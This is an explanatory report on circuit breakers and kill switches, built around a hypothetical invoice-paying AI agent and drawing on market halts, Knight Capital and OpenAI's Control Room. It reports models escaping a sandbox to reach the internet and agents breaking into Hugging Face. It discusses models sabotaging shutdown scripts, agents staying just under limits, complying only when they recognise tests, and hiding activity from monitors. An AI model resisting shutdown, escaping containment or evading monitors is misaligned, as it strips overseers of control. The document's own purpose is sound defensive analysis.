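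With *k* at 15 and *h* at 10, a week might go like this, with the rise beginning on day 5:

| Day | Wrong payments | Difference from 15 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | −7 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | −6 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | +7 | 8 |
| 7 | 19 | +4 | 12 (trip) |

The method also works if errors rise by one a day. *S* stays at zero until the daily count passes 15, then goes to 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the breaker trips on the day with 19 errors.

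If errors occur independently, this running-total breaker trips falsely about once in 26 years and takes 2.7 days on average to react when errors double. A breaker that trips at 24 errors in a single day trips falsely about as often, roughly once in 23 years, but takes 4.7 days on average to react. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so the company should expect more false trips than these figures suggest. For example, a supplier who resends 15 old invoices in one morning could trip either breaker.

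Counting raw alarms is a poor way to track errors when most alarms are false. The earlier monitor raised about 109 alarms a day. A doubling of errors would add only nine, and the daily number would vary by about ten anyway. The company should instead count duplicates that the accountants have confirmed, even though their checking adds to the delay. If the monitor catches 90% of duplicates, a doubling of errors raises the confirmed number from 9 to 18 a day, and the allowance and limit should come down a little to match.

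### What a day's delay is worth

A lower limit makes the breaker react sooner but trip falsely more often. Suppose a false trip costs £20,000 in overtime and late payments, and errors really double once a year. Ten extra duplicates a day cost £5,000, but if the agent handled much larger invoices, the same duplicates might cost £100,000.

| Limit *h* | Time between false trips | Delay when errors double | Yearly cost if each day's delay costs £5,000 | Yearly cost if each day's delay costs £100,000 |
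|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 weeks | 1.2 days | £362,000 | £474,000 |
| 5 | 8 months | 1.7 days | £38,000 | £199,000 |
| 10 | 26 years | 2.7 days | £14,000 | £266,000 |

With ordinary invoices, a limit of 10 is the cheapest of the three. Raising it to 15 would add another day's delay and prevent almost no false trips, so the yearly cost would rise again to about £18,000. With the larger invoices, a limit of 5 is best, even though it causes a false trip every eight months.

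The 26 years is not a literal forecast, since the agent, its suppliers and its workload will all have changed long before then. The costs are also guesses, but a company that writes them down can at least see which of them its threshold depends on.

The allowance makes the breaker slow to catch small, lasting increases in errors. If errors rise permanently from 10 a day to 14, they stay below *k*, and the breaker may take about a month to trip. The Alan Turing Institute warns more generally that a gradual decline can do a lot of harm without ever crossing a threshold. It also points out that in time-sensitive work, false trips may do more damage than the faults the breaker is meant to prevent.

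### Thirty years of adjusting a limit

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades and have repeatedly had to change the limits. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6%. The exchanges responded in 1988 with a rule to halt trading for an hour if the index fell by 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell by 400. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the US exchanges and their industry advisers, recounts what followed.

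When the rule began, 250 points was 12% of the index. By October 1997 the limit had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.54%. The breaker tripped for the first time on 27 October at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, prices kept falling, and at 3:30 a second limit closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, later concluded that the limits were far too low. The index had fallen that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945.

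The exchanges switched to percentages, with a first limit of 10%. In May 2010, the index dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without tripping the breaker. Since 2012, the limits have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, a broader index. The first two halt trading for 15 minutes, and the third ends it for the day.

The invoice breaker could fail in the same way as the 1988 rule. If the agent's workload grew from 10,000 payments a day to 15,000, an unchanged error rate would produce 15 wrong payments on a normal day. With *k* fixed at 15, the breaker would soon trip even though the agent was no less accurate. The company should set the allowance as a share of payments.

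### March 2020

The 7% limit tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days it tripped within six minutes of the market's opening, including 16 March, when it took one second. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped to calm the market. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

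The exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and prices usually settle down after the first few minutes of trading anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to isolate the effect of the halts and found a more mixed result. Just after the market reopened, volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, but people traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped on balance.

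### Four days in China

China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016 with limits of 5% and 7%. The first limit stopped trading for 15 minutes and the second for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading, the market hit the first limit at 1:12 p.m., according to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* It reopened 15 minutes later, hit the second limit after about six minutes of trading, and closed for the day at 1:33. On 7 January, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, after four trading days.

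According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell before prices reached the limit and trading stopped, which pushed prices down faster. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points was enough to end trading for the day. The US limits were similarly close in 1997, when a second halt also came soon after the first. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment.

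Economists disagree about how common the magnet effect is. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market mathematically, with and without a breaker. In the model, prices become much more volatile as they approach the limit, which makes a trip more likely, and the paper's data supported this. But WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that US traders tended to hold back just before the halts in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group saw no magnet effect either, because prices carried on past 7% after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to the limits. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, observed that the falls seemed to speed up on the way to the threshold.

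The trading halts of March 2020 can't settle the question, because on three of the four days bad news overnight had already pushed prices close to the 7% limit or past it before most people could trade. 18 March was the only day the market fell towards the limit gradually, over about two hours.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker, made unwanted trades for 45 minutes that eventually cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's order sanctioning the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened. A technician had installed new trading code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally had a counter that stopped it from buying or selling once a customer's order was complete, but engineers moved the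 counter to another part of the system in 2005 and never retested the function. Because the function no longer stopped when an order was complete, the server turned 212 orders into 4 million trades.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit. Senior staff saw the total climbing, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. Knight's main risk monitor relied on people to watch it, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

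The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss, without a CUSUM or any other statistics. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left the server with those that came in, much the same check as comparing payments with the ledger.

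### What carries over to AI

Knight's case is the closest to the invoice agent's. In both, a machine repeats a mistake faster than people can react, and the company already has the records that would reveal it. The company running the invoice agent should connect its limits directly to the payment system and test the connection whenever either changes. The history of the market limits is also useful, particularly for learning how to scale limits with volume and leave enough room between them.

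The stock market's 15-minute pause doesn't suit the agent. The pause gives traders time to read the news, find money and change their minds, so the market may behave differently when it reopens, but the agent will be the same after 15 minutes unless somebody has changed it. Exchanges can also calculate a share index every second, whereas the company may need a day to learn how many of its payments were wrong.

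The magnet effect requires someone who can see the limit coming and gains by acting before it is reached. The invoice agent probably has no reason to rush its payments before a halt, but people around it might. For example, a clerk who sees the running total at 9 may push a favourite supplier's bills through before the breaker trips.

A more likely problem is behaviour that stays just under the limit. A dishonest supplier who learns that the breaker trips at five duplicates an hour can send four. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) describe a similar case in which an attacker makes five transfers of $4,800 to one account because anything above $5,000 needs a second approval. They propose a separate rule that adds up transfers to the same destination. An agent could also learn to stay under a limit if training rewarded it for avoiding halts. The company can keep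 the exact limits out of the agent's prompts and records, although an agent that has tripped the breaker often enough might work them out.

### Slowing down before stopping

A breaker can slow a system without stopping it completely. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes graded responses for a future economy in which many AI agents trade with one another. The breaker would monitor for signs such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. It might first raise the cost of each transaction or limit how often certain agents can act. The strongest response would be to pause all non-essential activity across the system.

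The paper, a proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, gives no numerical thresholds and doesn't test whether these signs would appear in time. The invoice figures do support grading, though. A limit of 5 was too expensive for ordinary invoices because every false trip cost £20,000. If reaching 5 only meant that the agent had to hold payments over £2,000 for an accountant to check, a false trip might cost a few hundred pounds, and one every eight months would hardly matter. The full stop could stay at 10. When errors double, *S* takes about a day on average to get from the first limit to the second, compared with the six minutes or so that China's investors had. That gives the accountants some time to find the cause.

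### A trip score chosen by judgement

Marín and Chaudhary describe a more elaborate design called RiskGate. It compares an agent's recent pattern of actions with its usual pattern and blocks actions when the difference is too large. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting how large is too large. An emergency switch watches that algorithm for signs that it has become unstable, and trips when

0.6 × *z*ᵣ + 0.4 × *z*ₛ > 3

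Both *z* figures measure how many standard deviations a quantity is from normal. The first is for how much the algorithm's own reward is fluctuating, and the second is for how often the algorithm changes thresholds. When the circuit breaker trips, RiskGate goes back to fixed, cautious thresholds and blocks every tool not classed as safe.

Marín and Chaudhary call the weights "design-chosen priors", meaning they chose them by judgement, and they recommend adjusting them once a company has its own data. They give more weight to the fluctuating reward because it reflects actual results. They also describe the limit of 3 as roughly a combined three-sigma deviation, a common standard for an unusual event. That is right only if the two figures always move together. Otherwise, the switch is less sensitive than a three-sigma limit implies. If the figures are independent, their weighted sum has a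 standard deviation of about 0.72, so a score of 3 is more than four standard deviations from normal. If only one of them moves, the first has to pass 5 or the second 7.5 before the switch trips.

The learning algorithm's rewards also seem to conflict with the paper's stated preference for false alarms over missed dangers. The algorithm loses two points for a false alarm and one for a miss, which should push it towards fewer alarms and more misses. Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet tested RiskGate on a working agent, so nobody knows how often the switch would trip or whether it would trip in time. The switch also can't replace a count of wrong payments, because it measures the health of the threshold-setting algorithm, which could be stable while the agent paid duplicates at a steady rate.

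One rule in the design is still worth copying. The automatic part can tighten the thresholds, but only a person can loosen them. A fault or an attacker therefore can't make the system loosen them automatically. However, the thresholds may become stricter than necessary and stay that way until somebody intervenes.

### Starting again

Restarting too early can undo the benefit of stopping. Microsoft warns that a breaker may then switch back and forth between the stopped and trial states. Tomašev and colleagues would let the system return to full operation only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. They also want a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake. For the invoice agent, the accountants would find out what the extra errors had in common, and the company would then correct the agent or stop giving it those invoices.

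The usual software rule, which stops everything again after a single failure, would be much too strict for the trial that comes next. Even a healthy agent gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong, so in a trial of 1,000 payments it would make at least one mistake and be stopped again 63% of the time.

Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help much, because 1,000 payments are too few to tell the two error rates apart. On average, a healthy agent would make one mistake in that many payments and a faulty agent would make two. The breaker needed about 27,000 payments to detect the difference.

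A better trial focuses on the fault that caused the stop. Suppose the extra duplicates came from suppliers with new billing software. The company can give the agent 60 repeat invoices from those suppliers, with an accountant approving each decision before any money moves. If the agent handles all 60 correctly, the company can be 95% confident that the agent now gets fewer than 1 in 20 such invoices wrong. The agent can then return to ordinary invoices, starting with small amounts.

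The company also has to decide where to restart the running total. Starting *S* at 5 instead of 0 would make the breaker react nearly a day sooner if there were still 20 errors a day. If the repair has worked, *S* has only about a 0.5% chance of reaching 10 before it falls back to zero.

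## How a running AI system is stopped

When a breaker trips, something has to stop the system. Knight Capital never connected its limit to anything that could halt its orders, and OpenAI found a similar gap in the September 2026 incident mentioned earlier. Its monitors quickly caught a model in training that had reached the internet. But according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because of confusion about whether the monitoring system should have ended it automatically. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the model sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. OpenAI gave up training that model.

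OpenAI had already tightened its isolation and monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In November it announced a system for stopping jobs, the step that had gone wrong in September. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the jobs on the company's research machines and cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

### A stop order in Control Room

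Running a trained model to get output from it is called inference, and the software that does this on the chips is an inference engine. Researchers' programs send requests to these engines. An agent's program does so over and over: it gets a decision from the model, carries it out, and sends back the result so that the model can make the next decision. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out where Control Room comes in:

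1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation. The job registers with Control Room under an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run) and receives a job ID.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends a request with this ID to an inference engine.
3. The engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If it does, the model generates a response and the engine returns it.
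4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. The job's own program is still running and may send another request. The engine checks again, Control Room denies permission, and the job gets no output.

NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out that stopping a job doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction to shut down. The engine will refuse the job's request even if the job's program has a bug or the agent has tampered with it.

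OpenAI decided against putting a stop function in each researcher's code. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that many teams write this code and change it often, so the company considered it unsuitable for a critical safeguard. If 500 jobs each had their own stop function and 99% of the functions worked, nobody could stop the other five jobs, or know which five they were until they tried. All requests for model output pass through a much smaller amount of code, which is more uniform and easier to check.

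The weak point is an engine that skips the check, and CIOL reports that OpenAI continuously searches for unauthorised engines that might bypass Control Room. The hardware could also be at fault. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argues in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* that safety software is built on the assumption that the hardware is secure and that people can switch it off. He wants kill switches in the computing clusters.

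If Control Room fails, the engines refuse every request, which engineers call failing closed. If the engines carried on without an answer, anything that took Control Room offline, including an attack by an agent, would also disable the stop. But failing closed means that one fault in Control Room can halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI can tolerate losing an afternoon's research, but the same rule could be dangerous for a system that doctors were relying on during an operation.

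The 35-second delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers to permission checks. The engines handle so many requests that they reuse each answer for a short time instead of checking again for every request. If a job makes 100 requests a second and each answer lasts 35 seconds, the engine checks once instead of 3,500 times. But if an engine stored a "yes" just before the stop order, the job can keep getting output until that answer expires.

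OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. Control Room could, for example, send each stop order directly to the engines instead of waiting for stored answers to expire. An engine that missed the message would keep running, so Control Room would still need the expiry time as a backup.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. CIOL adds that OpenAI hasn't said how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Control Room doesn't cover ChatGPT, which runs on more centralised machines with their own procedures for taking a model offline.

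### What the delay costs

Suppose the company puts its invoice agent behind a similar system. The table shows how many payments the agent would make in three periods: Control Room's maximum delay, the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to show that a critical alarm is false, and the two and a half hours it took to stop the September run. The last column gives the same counts for an agent that works a thousand times faster.

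| Delay | Payments at 10,000 a day | Payments at 10 million a day |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4 | 4,051 |
| 30 minutes | 208 | 208,333 |
| 2.5 hours | 1,042 | 1,041,667 |

If every payment is a £500 mistake, the ordinary agent loses about £2,000 in 35 seconds and £104,000 in half an hour. The fast agent loses £2 million and £104 million over the same periods. Reducing the 35 seconds to zero would prevent four of the ordinary agent's mistaken payments, while a quicker decision could prevent hundreds.

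These delays matter little for a slow fault. If the ordinary agent's errors have doubled from 10 a day to 20, it makes an average of about 0.4 wrong payments in 30 minutes. The breaker in the earlier example took 2.7 days on average to detect that change, which allowed about 27 extra duplicates.

When a fault can cause losses quickly, the company may do better to stop the agent before reviewing the alarm. Suppose a needless stop costs £20,000, a review takes the full half-hour, and every payment during that time would be wrong if the alarm were true. For the ordinary agent, stopping first is cheaper if the chance that the alarm is true exceeds about 1 in 6. For the fast agent, the threshold would be about 1 in 50, even if a needless stop cost a hundred times as much.

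Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes OpenAI's goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". In July, OpenAI also described a more limited version for a model that works on long tasks. A monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but a user who is impatient for the result may resume the session without checking carefully.

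### What a stop leaves behind

Cutting off the model's output doesn't cancel the instructions it has already sent. If the invoice agent's last output was a list of 50 invoices to pay, the payment system can still pay them all. The company therefore needs a second cut-off at the payment system.

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product, blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work, such as passwords and access keys, according to Axios. An operator can apply it to a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A company has good reason to cut off the model's output as well, because blocking credentials prevents the agent from acting on earlier decisions, while cutting off output prevents it from making new ones.

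A stop can also interrupt a payment after the agent has sent the money but before the ledger has recorded it. When the agent restarts, the ledger shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again, creating the kind of duplicate the stop was meant to prevent. The usual remedy is to give every payment a unique reference before sending it, and to have the payment system reject any reference it has already processed.

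The company can reduce this problem by choosing the right kind of stop. *Control Channel*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, describes several commands. "Drain" prevents new work from starting but lets work in progress finish. "Pause" also prevents new work from starting, with an option to hold work in progress. "Cancel" ends a task. Draining would suit the invoice agent before a routine update, because the ledger would be complete when the agent stopped. If the agent were sending money to the wrong accounts, the company would want to hold all work immediately and sort out the half-finished payments later.

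#### Sub-agents and copies

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop other agents it has started. If the invoice agent gave a sub-agent 200 queries to send to suppliers, the sub-agent might keep sending them after its parent is stopped. CIOL explains that a stop in Control Room applies to all the models and engines working under the same job ID. A sub-agent that uses its parent's ID therefore loses its output too, but one registered as a separate job would continue. The company can avoid this by letting sub-agents obtain permissions only through their parent and withdrawing all of those permissions together. It also needs a record of which agent started which, so that it knows what else to stop.

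Permissions can also expire. If the agent's access to the payment system ends after five minutes unless something outside the agent renews it, stopping the renewals cuts off access even if the stop order never arrives. In five minutes the ordinary agent makes at most 35 more payments, but the fast one makes nearly 35,000. The fast agent therefore needs a much shorter limit, which means more renewals and more chances for an outage to interrupt good work.

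None of these methods can stop a copy of the model on somebody else's machine. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so even the original can't be shut down by unplugging one machine. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with valid authorisation. Withholding authorisation could in principle stop a copy anywhere, but only if every advanced chip had the mechanism, which would require countries to coordinate. The company can more easily prevent its agent from copying files out of its environment.

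#### Making actions reversible

Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that a supplier has already read. A bank may be able to recall a payment, and the company can make most of its payments reversible by holding each one in a queue for an hour before any money moves.

Suppose the agent goes wrong at 9:00 and a monitor raises an alert at 9:12. Staff use the full 30 minutes to review it, and the stop takes another 35 seconds. The agent has stopped by 9:43, and the company can cancel every bad payment because the queue holds each one for an hour, so none would have left before 10:00. This works however fast the agent makes payments, so the queue also protects the fast agent's owner. If the company took two and a half hours to act after the alert, as OpenAI did in September, about 700 of the ordinary agent's payments would already have gone. Suppliers who normally wait 30 days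 to be paid would hardly notice an extra hour.

The queue isn't a substitute for a monitor. A duplicate that nobody notices within the hour will leave the queue like any other payment.

#### People who depend on the system

Stopping the invoice agent would protect the company's money, but some suppliers may need to be paid that day. If clerks took over all 10,000 payments at two minutes each, the company would need about 42 of them working eight-hour days, and it probably no longer employs that many. In a more realistic safe state, the queue would be frozen, the accountants would have a list of everything in progress, and one clerk would pay the 200 most urgent invoices by hand, which would take just under seven hours. To prepare for this, the company has to decide which invoices count as urgent and keep employing someone who knows how to pay them by hand.

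Different systems need different safe states. A self-driving car should normally pull over, because cutting its power on a motorway could kill the passengers. A diagnostic system can pass its cases to a doctor if one is available. A fast, complete stop is right only when doing nothing is safer than carrying on for a few more minutes.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident shows how long a broad stop can last. The company paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. In mid-August, OpenAI said a significant number were still paused because they did not yet meet the new security standards. It was prioritizing safety and alignment work, which suggests that the pause had delayed safety research too.

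### The off-switch game

A stop is easier to carry out if the system has no reason to resist it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system would do better by its own standards to let a person switch it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a human. The robot shares the human's goal but doesn't know *U*, which may be negative. The human does know it. Switching off is worth 0. The robot has three options:

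- It can act at once, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the robot considers possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, by proposing the action and letting the human decide. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so this is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the value of either alternative, and the gain from deferring is

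Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) ≥ 0

The gain is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot learns from the human's decision, and it can use what it learns only if it leaves the off switch working.

Suppose the invoice agent shares the company's goal and is deciding whether to pay an invoice. Paying promptly is worth £10 if the invoice is genuine but loses £500 if it is a duplicate. The agent estimates a 1% chance of a duplicate, so the expected value of paying at once is 0.99 × £10 − 0.01 × £500, or £4.90. If an accountant who never makes mistakes can block the payment, the expected value rises to £9.90 because no duplicate is paid.

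The gain from deferring shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, and shrinks further if the accountant makes mistakes. Let *G* be the expected benefit from genuine invoices (£9.90 here), *L* the expected loss from duplicates (£5), and *e* the chance that the accountant gives the wrong verdict. Deferring is worth *G*(1 − *e*) − *Le*, because the accountant wrongly blocks some genuine payments and wrongly allows some duplicates. Paying at once is worth *G* − *L*, so deferring is better only if *e* is less than *L*/(*G* + *L*).

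| Agent's estimate of the chance of a duplicate | Value of paying at once | Gain from deferring to a perfect accountant | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £4.90 | £5.00 | 34% |
| 0.1% | £9.49 | £0.50 | 5% |
| 0% | £10.00 | £0 | 0% |

At the top of the table, but not in the middle, the agent gains by deferring to an accountant who is wrong 10% of the time. At the bottom, the agent is certain that the invoice is genuine, so it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect accountant and loses by deferring to one who ever makes a mistake.

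That is reasonable if the agent's certainty is justified. But the agent calculates the gain from its own estimates. If it puts the chance of a duplicate at 0.1% when the true figure is 10%, it will override the accountant when the company most needs the check. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) gives examples in which a system with mistaken assumptions about what people value disregards an order to shut down.

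The game also assumes that the system is trying to do what the human wants. The actual invoice agent was trained with a reward of one point for each payment without a complaint. If training has made it pursue those points, it learns nothing from an accountant's objection about how to earn more of them, and it only loses points by deferring. The game gives developers a reason to build systems that are uncertain about their objectives, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such systems.

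### Learning from interruptions

During training, a system can also learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose clerks interrupt the agent whenever it handles Belgian invoices, and it receives no reward while stopped. It may learn that Belgian invoices lead to low reward and begin to leave them unpaid, even though it could handle them well without the interruptions.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that avoid this. They treat an interruption as a temporary override in which something else chooses the system's actions. Roughly, a system is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them.

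One common method, Q-learning, already has this property. It keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available next. The formula uses the best next action even if the system doesn't take it, so the estimate for handling the Belgian invoice doesn't change if a clerk then forces the system to stop. A similar method, Sarsa, uses the next action the system actually takes, so frequent stops lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa isn't safely interruptible but that a small change makes it so.

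The proof for Q-learning requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation, so interruptions can't be constant from the start. Their probability can approach 100%, but only slowly. The result covers temporary interruptions to a system that goes on learning, not a permanent shutdown. It also doesn't carry over directly to language models, which developers often train with methods such as PPO that reinforce the outputs a model actually produced. Even so, a developer who scores every interrupted run as a failure is rewarding the model for avoiding interruptions.

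### Thornley's shutdown theorems

A system that plans ahead may have a reason to avoid being stopped even if nobody has interrupted it before. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when this leaves them worse off in other ways.

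A simplified version of the central argument needs these assumptions:

- The agent's preferences are complete. Given any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and any improvement to one of them breaks the tie.
- They are transitive. If it prefers A to B and is indifferent between B and C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of getting the better one.

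Suppose the invoice agent is indifferent between shutting down at noon and working a full day with 9,990 correct payments. A useful agent prefers 9,991 correct payments to 9,990, so by transitivity it also prefers a full day with 9,991 to shutting down at noon. The agent is therefore neutral about the shutdown button only if it expects to make exactly 9,990 correct payments. If it expects to make more, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button, and if it expects to make fewer, it has a reason to get someone to press it.

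Thornley's third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence its shutdown button. A slight preference about the button may therefore not matter in an impatient agent but lead a patient one to interfere. Unfortunately, patience also makes an agent useful for long projects. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will shut the agent down at noon, in which case it would lose 5,000 afternoon payments. Disabling the button would take an hour of the morning, in which the agent would otherwise earn about 417 payments. An agent that cares equally about morning and afternoon expects to save 500 payments, so it disables the button. An agent that gives the afternoon half as much weight leaves the button alone, because it values the saving at only 250 payments.

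Thornley proposes an agent with incomplete preferences. It would prefer a better full day to a worse one, and a better half-day to a worse one, but would have no preference between a full day and a half-day. An extra correct payment in the full day wouldn't change that, so the argument above wouldn't apply. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to behave roughly like this, but this is far from showing that it would work for an agent that handles money.

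The theorems concern agents with consistent preferences, and nobody knows whether language models have such preferences. The theorems therefore don't predict that the invoice agent will resist being stopped, but they show that competence alone doesn't make an agent neutral about its off switch. In some experiments, language models have sabotaged a shutdown script to continue a task, although researchers disagree about whether the models tend to resist shutdown or were confused by conflicting instructions.

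### Why the switch should not depend on the agent

These theories depend on facts that nobody can observe in an opaque system, such as how uncertain it is about its goal and whether its preferences are complete. The company can only order stops and see what the agent does. If the agent complies with 300 test orders in a row, the company can be 95% confident that it would resist fewer than 1 in 100 orders of that kind. But a real emergency may look quite different from a test. An agent that has learned to get high scores from its grader might also comply whenever it recognises a test and behave differently otherwise.

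A stop should therefore work whether or not the agent accepts it. Control Room does this for model output, because the engine enforces the refusal. Expired credentials and frozen payments don't need the agent's cooperation either. But before anyone orders a stop, an uncooperative agent could hide its activity from the monitor or start work under a different ID. That makes it worthwhile to train agents to accept stops, but the company shouldn't rely on the training having worked.

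The company should still run stop tests, mainly to check that the switch works. It can order a stop without warning on an ordinary working day and count the payments the agent makes afterwards. If the system works as designed, the agent should make no more than about four. The company should also check that the sub-agents have stopped and that the clerk can find the list of urgent invoices. OpenAI had expected the September run to stop automatically, and discovered during a real incident that it didn't.

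## Who can order a stop and how it is verified

When the company orders its invoice agent to stop, other firms may have to carry out parts of the order. The agent's program may run on a cloud provider's servers, its decisions come from a model on the developer's servers, and its payments go through a bank. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where somebody could halt such a system: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the servers that run the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. Nobody controls all six, and a halt at one can leave work running at another.

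### Four powers to stop

The operator, here the company that uses the agent, can shut down the agent's program, withdraw its passwords and ask the bank to freeze its payments. The operator needs nobody's permission to do this, and its accountants will probably be the first to see a fault. But it can't stop the developer's model from serving other customers, whose agents may have the same fault.

The developer can cut off the model's output for one customer or for all of them. If an update made every agent built on the model issue duplicate payments, the developer could stop thousands of agents with one decision. However, it can't see its customers' ledgers, so it may not know anything is wrong. It also can't recall payment instructions the agents have already sent, or stop a copy of the model running on someone else's machines.

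A government can force a company to stop an AI system when the company would rather keep it running, and it can give orders to the developer, the cloud provider and the bank on the same day. But it usually depends on those companies to carry out the orders, has little power over firms abroad, and can't restrict access more precisely than the companies' controls allow. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block a known way around the model's safeguards. A company that used Fable 5 to process invoices could have lost access for 19 days because of a problem unrelated to that work.

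An automatic system, such as a circuit breaker, can act within seconds. It can operate only the controls it is connected to, and it can't distinguish a fault in a batch of payments from the year-end rush. Its main advantage is that it doesn't depend on people, who often fail to use a stop they have. In February 2026, a man lay trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders walked past the stop button. He died ten days later. Perez also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one.

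### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. The developer must build such a system so that the person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the 2024 text, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, so the original date may no longer hold.

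Under Article 26, an operator must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. National authorities can order a company to correct a risky system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, which can include disabling it. The company may have up to 15 working days to comply. In that time, a system as busy as the invoice agent would make more than 150,000 payments. The Commission can also require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models. The Act does not give any public authority the power to order a halt through the Article 14 button.

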